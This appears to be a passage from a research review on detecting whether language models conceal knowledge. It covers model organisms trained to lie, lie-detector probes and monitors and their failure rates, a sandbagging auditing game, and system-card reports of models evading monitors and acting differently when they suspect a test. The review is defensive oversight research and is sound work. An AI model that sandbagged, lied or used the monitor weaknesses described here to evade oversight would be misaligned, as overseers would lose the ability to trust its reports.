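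Asking neutrally is less useful with a model trained to conceal, because it may give the same false answer every time. Researchers instead test whether the model uses the belief in other tasks. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* describes three families of secret-keeping models: one gives hints about a secret word, one follows an encoded instruction, and one writes for a user of a particular gender. All of them deny knowing the secret when asked. The researchers tested the gender models with two-option questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender. The models did about as well as an ordinary model that had the gender in its prompt.

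Cooney and colleagues tried tasks less like the training data, such as translating a sentence into French, where some word endings depend on the speaker's gender. One model from that earlier study was supposed to believe the user was female, but it assumed the user was a man 23% of the time. They also surveyed seven families of model organisms and found little evidence that most of them hold the beliefs they are supposed to be hiding. The makers of password-locked models had checked only that performance changed with the password, and Taylor and colleagues say theirs "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging".

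Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 model organisms of their own from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models, using seven designs. In two of the designs, the model hides a belief about the user's gender. In another, it underperforms on maths questions asked in English, and in another it makes up citations when answering questions about AI safety. All the models write out their reasoning before they reply, and they mention the hidden behaviour in the reasoning but deny it in the reply. The researchers removed any reply whose reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

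The beliefs carried over fairly well to new tasks. The gender models acted on the assigned gender in 60% of cases with the older Qwen model and 78% with the newer one. The maths models reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions. Even a model that fully held the belief wouldn't reach 100%, because the tasks made the belief relevant but didn't always require it.

This kind of checking is somewhat circular, as Cooney and colleagues acknowledge. To show that a model believes something it denies, researchers need a way to detect the lie, so they can only test models whose lies an existing method can detect. A model that concealed its belief in every setting would be left out.

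### Lie detectors on models told to lie and trained to lie

Cooney and colleagues compared four lie detectors.

- **Chain-of-thought monitor:** another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, reads the conversation and the written reasoning, and rates how likely it is that the model lied.
- **Apollo probe:** a classifier trained on activations from models instructed to be honest or deceptive, and applied to the whole reply.
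- **Did-You-Lie probe:** after the reply, the researchers ask the model whether it lied. The probe reads the activations where the model says yes or no, so it can work even if that answer is false too.
- **Unrelated Questions:** the researchers ask 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects, and a classifier uses the probabilities the model gives to each answer.

They first tested 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, using prompts that induced them to lie about trivia they could answer correctly. All four detectors worked better on more capable models, and their accuracy had rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 with a general measure of capability. The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy was 0.64 on a small Qwen3 model and 0.95 on several newer models. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies a detector catches and the share of honest replies it passes, so guessing scores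 0.5.

The detectors did much worse on the 13 trained models. The table gives medians, except for the monitor's first figure, which is the range for the two Qwen models before this training.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, told to lie | Balanced accuracy, trained to lie | AUROC, told to lie | AUROC, trained to lie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitor | 0.95–0.97 | 0.82 | – | – |
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
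| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated Questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The researchers set the threshold for each detector except the monitor so that the detector flagged 1% of replies to ordinary requests. If the false-alarm rate stayed at 1% on the trained models, the Apollo probe's balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean it caught about 5% of lies, and the Did-You-Lie probe's 0.65 would mean it caught about 31%. But both probes had an AUROC of 0.75, so they ranked lies above honest replies about equally well, and much of the difference in balanced accuracy probably comes from where the thresholds fell. Both probes still carried some signal, but an overseer using the Apollo probe with its original threshold would have missed nearly all the lies.

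The monitor's 0.82 is also hard to interpret because the researchers kept only lies that were visible in the written reasoning, which the monitor read. It would have less evidence if a model concealed something without writing about it. On older models that don't write out their reasoning, such as Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B, the monitor scored only 0.52 and 0.53, even when prompts had induced the lies.

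Cooney and colleagues tested whether training caused the drop by giving an ordinary Qwen model the instructions they had used to create the gender models. The Apollo probe and Unrelated Questions were close to chance on this model too (0.50 and 0.51), so they failed because of the kind of lie rather than the training. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so training seems to have weakened that probe. This control covered only the gender lie and one base model.

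### Detectors that learn one kind of lie

Lie detectors often fail on new kinds of lie, even when the model hasn't been trained to conceal. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, published by Anthropic, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) collected about 200,000 replies from open models in 12 settings designed to produce lies. They trained Gemma 3 models on half of the lie types to detect whether the assistant had lied, and tested them on the other half.

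AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training. On other types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the same model without the extra training. Sandbagging was the hardest to detect with a detector trained on other lies, but training on one kind of false claim of inability did help detect deliberately weak chess moves. Detectors seemed to transfer between settings that looked alike, which suggests that they had learned how each kind of lie looks rather than what the different kinds have in common.

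Hopkins and colleagues suggest three reasons. A model may have no access to why it gave an answer, so training can't teach it to report the reason. Some of the supposed lies may have been reflexes. And playing a role may change what the model believes while the role lasts. The study's labels were also uncertain, since about 25% of them changed when GPT-5 reviewed the candidate lies. A larger model, Qwen3-235B, had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 with simple prompts and no special training, but some of the conversations included an explicit instruction to lie, which would make those lies easy to spot.

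An overseer usually won't have labelled examples of the concealment they are looking for, so the 0.70 to 0.75 is probably a better guide than the 0.95. But these detectors gave their verdicts as text, and a probe that reads activations could generalise better, especially if it were trained on many kinds of lie.

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Telling FIBS* with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. In nearly all of them, the transcript shows whether the model's statement is false, for example because the model misreports a result that appears earlier in the conversation. Their most flexible probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and many tokens. They also ask the model whether it was truthful, insert "Yes" and then "No" as its reply, and take the difference between the probe's two scores, which cancels anything about the conversation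 that raises both equally.

One test of the probe used model organisms from Cooney and colleagues. Two of these models denied having the same hidden goal, but only one was lying. With the written reasoning removed, the two transcripts had the same structure, so the text couldn't show which denial was false. The probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 0.995, catching 94% of the lies with a false-alarm rate of 3%.

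So for at least some trained lies, the signal was still in the activations, but in a form that the simpler probes couldn't use. However, a probe that detects false denials of a goal might still miss a model that hides an ability by underperforming on a test. Also, these organisms were trained on replies that the models had given under instructions, with the instructions then removed. Cooney and colleagues point out that the organisms may still resemble models told to lie because of this, and that lies with a different origin could look different in the activations.

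### An auditing game

Taylor and colleagues tested whether auditors could tell which models were sandbagging. A red team prepared five models, two sandbagging and three benign. A blue team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, trying different prompts and using probes, then another 80 hours in which it could also train the models. The blue team gave each model a probability of sandbagging, which counted as correct if it was at least 90% for a sandbagger or at most 50% for a benign model.

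| Model | Actual status | Blue team's probability without training | Probability with training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one of the five models correctly at first, and two once it could train them. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. In the first phase, the team even concluded that Cedar was the only model that should be deployed, though the scoring rules probably encouraged it to exaggerate its confidence. The team had done relatively well in an earlier trial with simpler models.

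The probes were lie detectors, trained on activations from a model told to pretend to be honest or dishonest. On many of the tests, they scored Cedar higher than a small model known to be benign. After the game, the researchers confirmed that Cedar also scored higher when it was sandbagging than when the password unlocked its abilities, even after accounting for which answers were right. The probe scores were real evidence, and probably the best the team had in the first phase.

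The team had good reasons not to trust the probes. They gave false alarms on benign models that the team couldn't correct for, and they gave no useful sign of Oak's sandbagging. In tic-tac-toe, they tended to give Cedar higher scores when it played correctly than when it blundered. Tests on models prompted to sandbag showed that the probes for Oak weren't working, but passing such a test couldn't establish that a probe would detect trained sandbagging. The team therefore relied mostly on transcripts and prompting, which misled it.

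Training worked better. The team trained a model on one correct solution to a task from a test, then measured how much its score on the whole test rose. This fully restored Cedar's performance. The team didn't have time during the game to try the method on the only test where Oak had been sandbagging, but afterward it raised Oak's score there by 35 percentage points. However, training on one solution also raised Baobab's score by 10 points on a difficult science test, and the known benign model's score by 10 points on a set of reasoning problems. A model whose score rises after training could therefore have been sandbagging or have honestly failed to perform.

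That ambiguity matters less if the overseer only wants to know what the model can do, because training removes both causes of a low score. Taylor and colleagues recommend training for this purpose. It requires a correct solution to a task of the same kind, since training Oak on other tasks barely improved its performance on the one it was sandbagging on. Researchers may have no such solution for open-ended work. The evidence comes from only ten models, counting the trial, and a single blue team.

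### Readings of knowledge in models that conceal

The secret-keeping models can be used to test more directly whether hidden knowledge remains readable. The researchers gave a smaller language model information from inside the secret-keeping model and asked it to guess the secret. Some of this information came from converting a middle layer's activations into words, as if that layer were the last. In one example, which the researchers chose for clarity, a model said it had no information about the user's gender while its activations pointed strongly to female.

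These internal readings consistently improved the guesses, but the best methods used only prompts and replies. Getting the model to state the secret gives an overseer stronger evidence than a reading that suggests it. The guesser also knew what kind of secret to look for, and when the secret was gender, there were only two possibilities. Finding a secret without knowing its kind would be much harder.

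Chinese models trained to censor political subjects are a less artificial case, since nobody built them for research. Casademunt and colleagues tested two Qwen3 models on 90 questions with more than 1,500 associated facts. Over ten replies to each question, the smaller model originally gave 26% of the facts. It gave 73% after further training on honesty that included nothing about the censored subjects, so it must already have held the additional facts. Changes to the prompt also made three much larger Chinese models more truthful, but no method eliminated false replies.

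The censored models were quite good at recognising their own falsehoods when the researchers presented their replies as another model's. Their verdicts were nearly as accurate as those of an uncensored model. Asking them directly whether they had said anything inaccurate was less reliable, and the smaller Qwen model said it had been inaccurate more often after truthful replies than after false ones. Probes trained on unrelated statements did nearly as well as the models' own verdicts for the smaller Qwen model, and somewhat worse for the larger one.

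This censorship may be easier to detect than deliberate concealment. The researchers chose questions that tended to produce falsehoods, and they preferred questions the models sometimes answered truthfully to ones the models always refused. They also left out replies that were hard to label as true or false. Most of these results concern false claims about the world, but a bare "I don't know" is harder for an overseer to assess.

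Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, studied that case using denials from four open models. They showed the models questions about hazardous subjects and asked only whether the models knew the answers. The models sometimes denied knowing answers that other tests had shown they knew. Nobody had trained them specifically for the experiment, so the false denials presumably came from their developers' ordinary safety training.

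Most of the lies were denials, so a detector could do well without reading any activations. On Llama 3.3 70B, checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. The researchers therefore looked separately at replies that said exactly "I do not know the answer." Of these, 78 were false and 112 were honest. A detector that used only the words of the reply would score 0.5 on this set.

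To measure whether a model knows an answer, they used 60 general questions that the models could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as questions about unrecorded details of real places. They inserted the same denials after every question and defined v as the direction from the average activation for the unanswerable questions to the average for the answerable ones. This method requires no examples of lies, and the wording of the denials can't affect v because it is the same for both sets of questions.

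A direction chosen at random will score a little above or below 0.5 on a sample this small, so the researchers compared v with 1,000 random directions. On the identical denials, v clearly beat nearly all of them on two of the four models, narrowly did so on a third, and failed to on the fourth. The researchers also tested lie detectors built from activations recorded while the models played honest and deceptive characters. These detectors mostly responded to the wording of a reply. When the wording was held constant, their main versions did no better on Llama and Qwen than random directions could.

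This is fairly direct but still weak evidence that a reading of knowledge can sometimes distinguish a false "I don't know" from an honest one where a lie detector can't. The false and honest denials followed different questions, so v might partly track how difficult or familiar a question is, as pre-answer signals seem to. A classifier could also tell the answerable questions from the unanswerable ones by their text 95% of the time. A second version with more closely matched questions lowered this to 86% and met all 11 criteria the researchers had set beforehand. But when they set thresholds to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any model.

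The hazardous questions come from WMDP, which Dingeto also used. When Cooney and colleagues had another model check WMDP, it flagged about 30% of the questions as having a wrong answer key, several defensible answers or no correct answer. Such errors make it harder to establish which answers a model knows.

Al Zami and colleagues also tested v on models trained to deny knowing the user's gender, and the results were weaker. On Llama, v beat the random directions by only a few hundredths of AUROC, and on Mistral it didn't beat them. This may be partly because v came from general-knowledge questions, and a fact about the user could look different in the activations. Dingeto got more encouraging results with models trained to sandbag, but that test gave the model a list containing the right answer, which makes knowledge easier to detect than when the model simply denies having it.

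None of these figures measures how well a signal would hold up in a model trained to evade it. Earlier research has found that a model trained against a known probe can learn to defeat it. Taylor and colleagues barred their red team from this kind of training, to represent a developer that keeps its probes out of training. Cooney and colleagues left it for future work.

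## What an overseer may conclude from a knowing signal

Suppose a model gives a wrong answer, and a detector flags the answer because the model's activations favour a different one. The overseer can't tell from the detector's AUROC alone how likely it is that the model is concealing something, because that also depends on where the overseer sets the threshold and how common concealment is.

### The chance that a flag is right

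Let p be the share of wrong answers that involve concealment, h the share of those that the detector flags, and f the share of other wrong answers that it flags. Out of all wrong answers, the detector correctly flags a fraction p·h and mistakenly flags a fraction (1 − p)·f. Bayes' rule divides the correct flags by all the flags:

P(concealed | flag) = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·f).

Dingeto measured an AUROC of 0.718 on a model that answered wrongly unless the prompt contained a trigger. Converting this into values for h and f requires assuming that the scores of concealed and unknown answers follow bell curves of equal width, and that p is 5%. These assumptions are not Dingeto's. The curves are an approximation, since Dingeto's score D can't fall below zero. The 5% is a guess, and p would be hard to measure without a detector that already worked.

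If d is the distance between the two curves in standard deviations, a random concealed score minus a random unknown one has an average of d and a standard deviation of √2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is above zero, which is Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x. An AUROC of 0.718 therefore gives d = 0.82.

An overseer who accepts a false-alarm rate of 10% needs a threshold 1.28 standard deviations above the average unknown score. That threshold is 0.46 standard deviations above the average concealed score, and about 32% of concealed answers exceed it. So out of 1,000 wrong answers, the detector flags 16 of the 50 concealed ones and 95 of the other 950, which means 14% of its 111 flags are right.

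The table repeats the calculation for other values of p and for the best AUROC of Dingeto's D, 0.892 on a password-locked model. The false-alarm rate is 10% throughout.

| Wrong answers that involve concealment | Flags that are right, AUROC 0.718 | Flags that are right, AUROC 0.892 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 6% |
| 5% | 14% | 26% |
| 20% | 44% | 63% |
| 50% | 76% | 87% |

The base rate of concealment matters more here than the quality of the detector. A stricter threshold helps somewhat. With a base rate of 5%, an AUROC of 0.718 and a false-alarm rate of 1%, about 26% of flags are correct, but the detector misses more than 93% of the concealed answers.

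These figures may well be optimistic for open questions, where failed recall can also set off the detector. Lie detectors have a similar weakness, and Cooney and colleagues conclude that current ones can't support high-confidence claims about what a model believes.

A flag that is right 14% of the time can justify a closer look but is far too weak to support an accusation. If a further check would always expose concealment, it is worth running whenever exposing concealment is worth at least seven times the resources the check uses.

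### Pooling many questions

An overseer will usually have more than one question. Suppose there are 25 on the same subject, and the model either conceals all the answers or knows none of them. If the scores vary independently, their average varies a fifth as much as a single score (one over the square root of 25), while the gap between concealing and ignorant models stays the same. The separation therefore grows from 0.82 to 4.1 standard deviations. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, the overseer would catch 99.7% of concealing models. At 1%, the overseer would still catch 96%. If 5% of models were concealing answers, 83% of those flagged at this lower rate would be concealing them.

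Averaging cancels noise that differs from question to question, but not a bias that shifts every score in the same direction. Taylor and colleagues' red team found such a bias when it trained models to overuse double negatives. The habit caused false alarms from the blue team's probes and would affect the twenty-fifth reply as much as the first. The prompt's wording could have a similar effect, as could later training that moves a model's activations away from those used to fit the probe.

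If ρ is the share of the variation in scores that comes from something common to the whole set, the separation over n questions is

d × √(n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)).

With ρ at 0.2, the separation over 25 questions is only 1.7. Adding questions doesn't help much, because the separation can never exceed d/√ρ, or about 1.8. An overseer who doesn't notice the correlation, and sets the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate as if the scores were independent, would get false alarms on 17% of ignorant models.

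The gain also shrinks if the model conceals only some of the answers, because the others dilute the average. If it conceals five of 25, the separation falls from 4.1 to 0.82, the same as for a single question.

| What the overseer scores | Separation | Caught at a 1% false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One question | 0.82 | 7% |
| 25 independent questions, all concealed | 4.1 | 96% |
| 25 independent questions, 10 concealed | 1.6 | 24% |
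| 25 independent questions, 5 concealed | 0.82 | 7% |
| 25 questions with ρ = 0.2, all concealed | 1.7 | 26% |

So pooling would be unlikely to detect a model that hid only a few dangerous details in a broad biology test. An overseer can do better by asking only questions whose answers a concealing model would have reason to hide. Subtracting the model's average score on harmless questions of similar difficulty should also help, since a habit like the double negatives would raise both averages. Neither step removes a bias that affects only the suspect subject, and pooling never identifies which answers the model concealed.

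### What to check after a flag

A flag can have several innocent explanations, and different checks address different ones. An overseer can reasonably start with the checks that take few resources and don't change the model.

1. Recalibrate the output. The overseer can rotate the answer options, remove any "Unknown" option, and fit a new threshold on questions with known answers. If this doesn't restore the right answers, a misplaced threshold or a preference for one letter isn't a sufficient explanation. If it does, the model had computed the answers and lost them at the output. The bias could still be deliberate.

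2. Offer a cue, or the passage the model learned from. This tests for failed recall. If the model fails even to complete the original passage, failed recall is a poor explanation, and the remaining candidates are concealment and a false alarm. If it succeeds, the cue may have given the answer away, so the overseer should try the same cue on a model that never learned the fact. A concealing model might also "remember" as soon as ignorance looks implausible.

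3. Let the model reason. Reasoning recovers many facts that models can't recall directly, so a model that still denies knowing the answer probably isn't just short of time. An answer that does appear may be one the model worked out rather than one it had stored. A model that wants to conceal can also use the extra time to plan.

4. Compare an earlier checkpoint. If an earlier version reliably gave the answer, the model didn't simply miss the fact in its original training. But later training could have damaged recall, made the model abstain too often, removed the fact or taught the model to conceal it. Only the developer's training records are likely to settle which. An outside tester without the checkpoint has less to go on. Dingeto reports that the main way in which the options' activations differ within each question gives a direction similar to the recognition direction, with no labels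 needed. That might replace the probe, but it can't show that the model once answered honestly.

5. Train a copy on a demonstration. One correct solution restored the performance of the sandbagging models in the auditing game, while training them not to refuse was ineffective. For factual questions, the overseer has to train on some questions and test on others, because a model that has just seen an answer now knows it. If the score stays low, a real lack of ability becomes more likely, although Taylor and colleagues warn that a model with its own strategy might resist. If the score rises, the model could do more than it showed, but an honest model that needed an example might improve as well.

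An overseer can use Bayes' rule to update on each result in turn. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a cue helps 60% of the models with an innocent explanation but only 20% of the concealing ones. A failure to improve is then twice as likely from a concealing model (80% against 40%). The odds of concealment after the original flag were 16 to 95, so they become 32 to 95, and the chance of concealment rises from 14% to 25%. As with pooled questions, this works only if the results are independent, so two checks that fail for the same reason should count roughly as one.

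The overseer may also have to convince someone else. In the auditing game, the blue team could win only if a referee rated its evidence for each accusation at least 4 out of 7 for legibility. Probe scores did badly on legibility, partly because it was hard to tell what a normal score would be. An answer the model eventually gives is much easier to present, and anyone can check whether it is right.

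### When the detector stays silent

A missing flag is weak evidence of ignorance, because the detector misses about two thirds of concealed answers. Under the same assumptions as before and with a false-alarm rate of 10%, a missing flag on a single question lowers the chance of concealment only from 5% to 3.8%.

Pooling questions helps an overseer rule out concealment only if concealing models have the signal. If they all have it, and 25 independent questions raise no alarm at the 1% threshold, the chance that the model is concealing all 25 answers falls from 5% to about 0.2%. But some concealing models may lack it. Dingeto cites work by Bailey and colleagues in which models kept their harmful behaviour while their activations completely evaded a probe. Suppose that one concealing model in five scores exactly like an ignorant one. Then the absence of alarms can't bring the chance of concealment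 below about 1%, however many questions the overseer adds.

A low signal can also have a more innocent cause, such as a probe fitted on a different kind of task. Before taking a low signal as evidence of ignorance, an overseer should at least check that the probe responds to facts the model knows and does not conceal, as examiners do with the "target" items in a P300 test. A probe that passes this check works on the model in some cases, but it may still fail when the model conceals what it knows.

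### Authorised and unauthorised withholding

Even a perfect detector of concealment would flag many cases where someone had asked the model to conceal something. A model might be told to withhold next year's prices, a customer's medical details or a dangerous recipe. A knowing signal measures whether the model has the answer, so it can be equally high whether or not anyone allowed the model to withhold it.

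Whether a model is permitted to hold back depends on facts outside the signal, such as the operator's instructions, the developer's policies and the purpose of the test. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes some biological tests that used a "helpful-only" version of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had trained to drop its usual safety refusals so that they wouldn't hide what the model could do. In two transcripts, this version was working on a task that involved getting past the screening of DNA orders, and its reasoning indicated that it would not try too hard at that part. Anthropic says that such behaviour wouldn't be concerning in the ordinary model but was not what the company intended in this version.

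Authorised withholding also makes flags harder to use. In the example of 1,000 wrong answers, 16 of the 111 flags correctly identified concealment. If four fifths of those 16 concealed answers were authorised, only about three of the 111 flags would point to concealment that should worry the overseer.

A developer can reduce this problem by requiring models to refuse openly. If a model must say "I can't discuss that" whenever it is authorised to withhold information, it never has permission to give a false "I don't know". The overseer would still have to show that a particular "I don't know" was false. But sometimes the existence of a secret is itself confidential, and an open refusal would reveal it.

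### What developers do now

For the sandbagging check in the same system card, from June 2026, Anthropic used transcripts rather than a measure of what the model knows. Another model, Claude Mythos Preview, graded 2,440 transcripts from tests of AI research, biology and hacking for signs of refusal, deliberate inaccuracy or low effort. Researchers read the nine that scored above a low threshold, including the two about DNA screening. In six of the others, the helpful-only model considered refusing but decided to help, and in the last, Mythos 5 declined to exploit a loophole in a benchmark. Anthropic found no concerning sandbagging by the final model.

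It calls this check lightweight, and the check covered no tests that were critical to the company's main risk decisions. The check is best at finding models that write about holding back, because the grader would have little to find if a model silently gave a plausible wrong answer.

Anthropic does read activations for another purpose, to find out whether a model thinks it is being tested. It compared two measures based on activations and a third based on the model's own rating of how realistic the situation seemed. All three separated tests from real use and rose when a scenario was more suspicious, yet the correlations between them were small. They may capture different kinds of awareness, or some may be mostly noise. Signals of knowing could also correlate weakly, so an overseer who has two of them should check whether they agree on individual questions, even if each does well on average.

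OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is more pessimistic about sandbagging. OpenAI says a monitor that sees only a model's actions would struggle to tell deliberate underperformance from a lack of ability. Reading the model's written reasoning should help, but when OpenAI told Astra to underperform without getting caught, it seemed able to evade monitors built to detect sandbagging. The news site Transformer quotes the company as saying that if Astra tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it." This test shows what Astra can do when told to, and OpenAI's other tests suggest that it breaks safety rules less often than its predecessor. OpenAI is still investigating alternatives, including activation monitoring.

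### Models that suspect a test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests many of these models before release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several of the properties that let overseers monitor AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI expected.

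The case for developing signals that come from activations is getting stronger, partly because models need to write less down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of the findings, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous limit of about six minutes. As more of the work moves out of the text, reading the text reveals less about it.

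The models also often suspect that they are being tested. In one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning. The evaluator Apollo Research found that Astra voiced similar suspicions in 41.1% of samples at one reasoning setting and 50.6% at a higher one. OpenAI reports that, given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo did not consider the low rate of misbehaviour substantial evidence about whether the model is aligned.

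A model that suspects it is being tested may not be concealing anything and may simply try harder, but its suspicion still makes a knowing signal harder to interpret. If the model suspects a test even under supposedly honest conditions, it may hold back there too, and the overseer would then count a concealed answer as an unknown one. Suspicion could also shift the scores on every question in a test, and pooling can't remove a bias that all the scores share.

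How much suspicion changes behaviour is less clear. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task that invited cheating. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (57% against 53%). The results, which peralice calls very tentative, come from a single environment.

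Anthropic's figures for Mythos 5.2 suggest a wider effect. In 43% of audit transcripts, internal readings linked the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. However, cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company says little about whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

Both results concern conduct rather than knowledge. An overseer could still adapt peralice's comparison to a knowing signal by asking the model the same questions with and without the line about a benchmark. If the answers got worse with the line while the signal stayed high, that would be better evidence of concealment than a high signal alone, because neither a missing fact nor a fixed bias in the output would explain the change. The line could still have impaired recall, so the overseer would also need to try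 an unrelated line of the same length.
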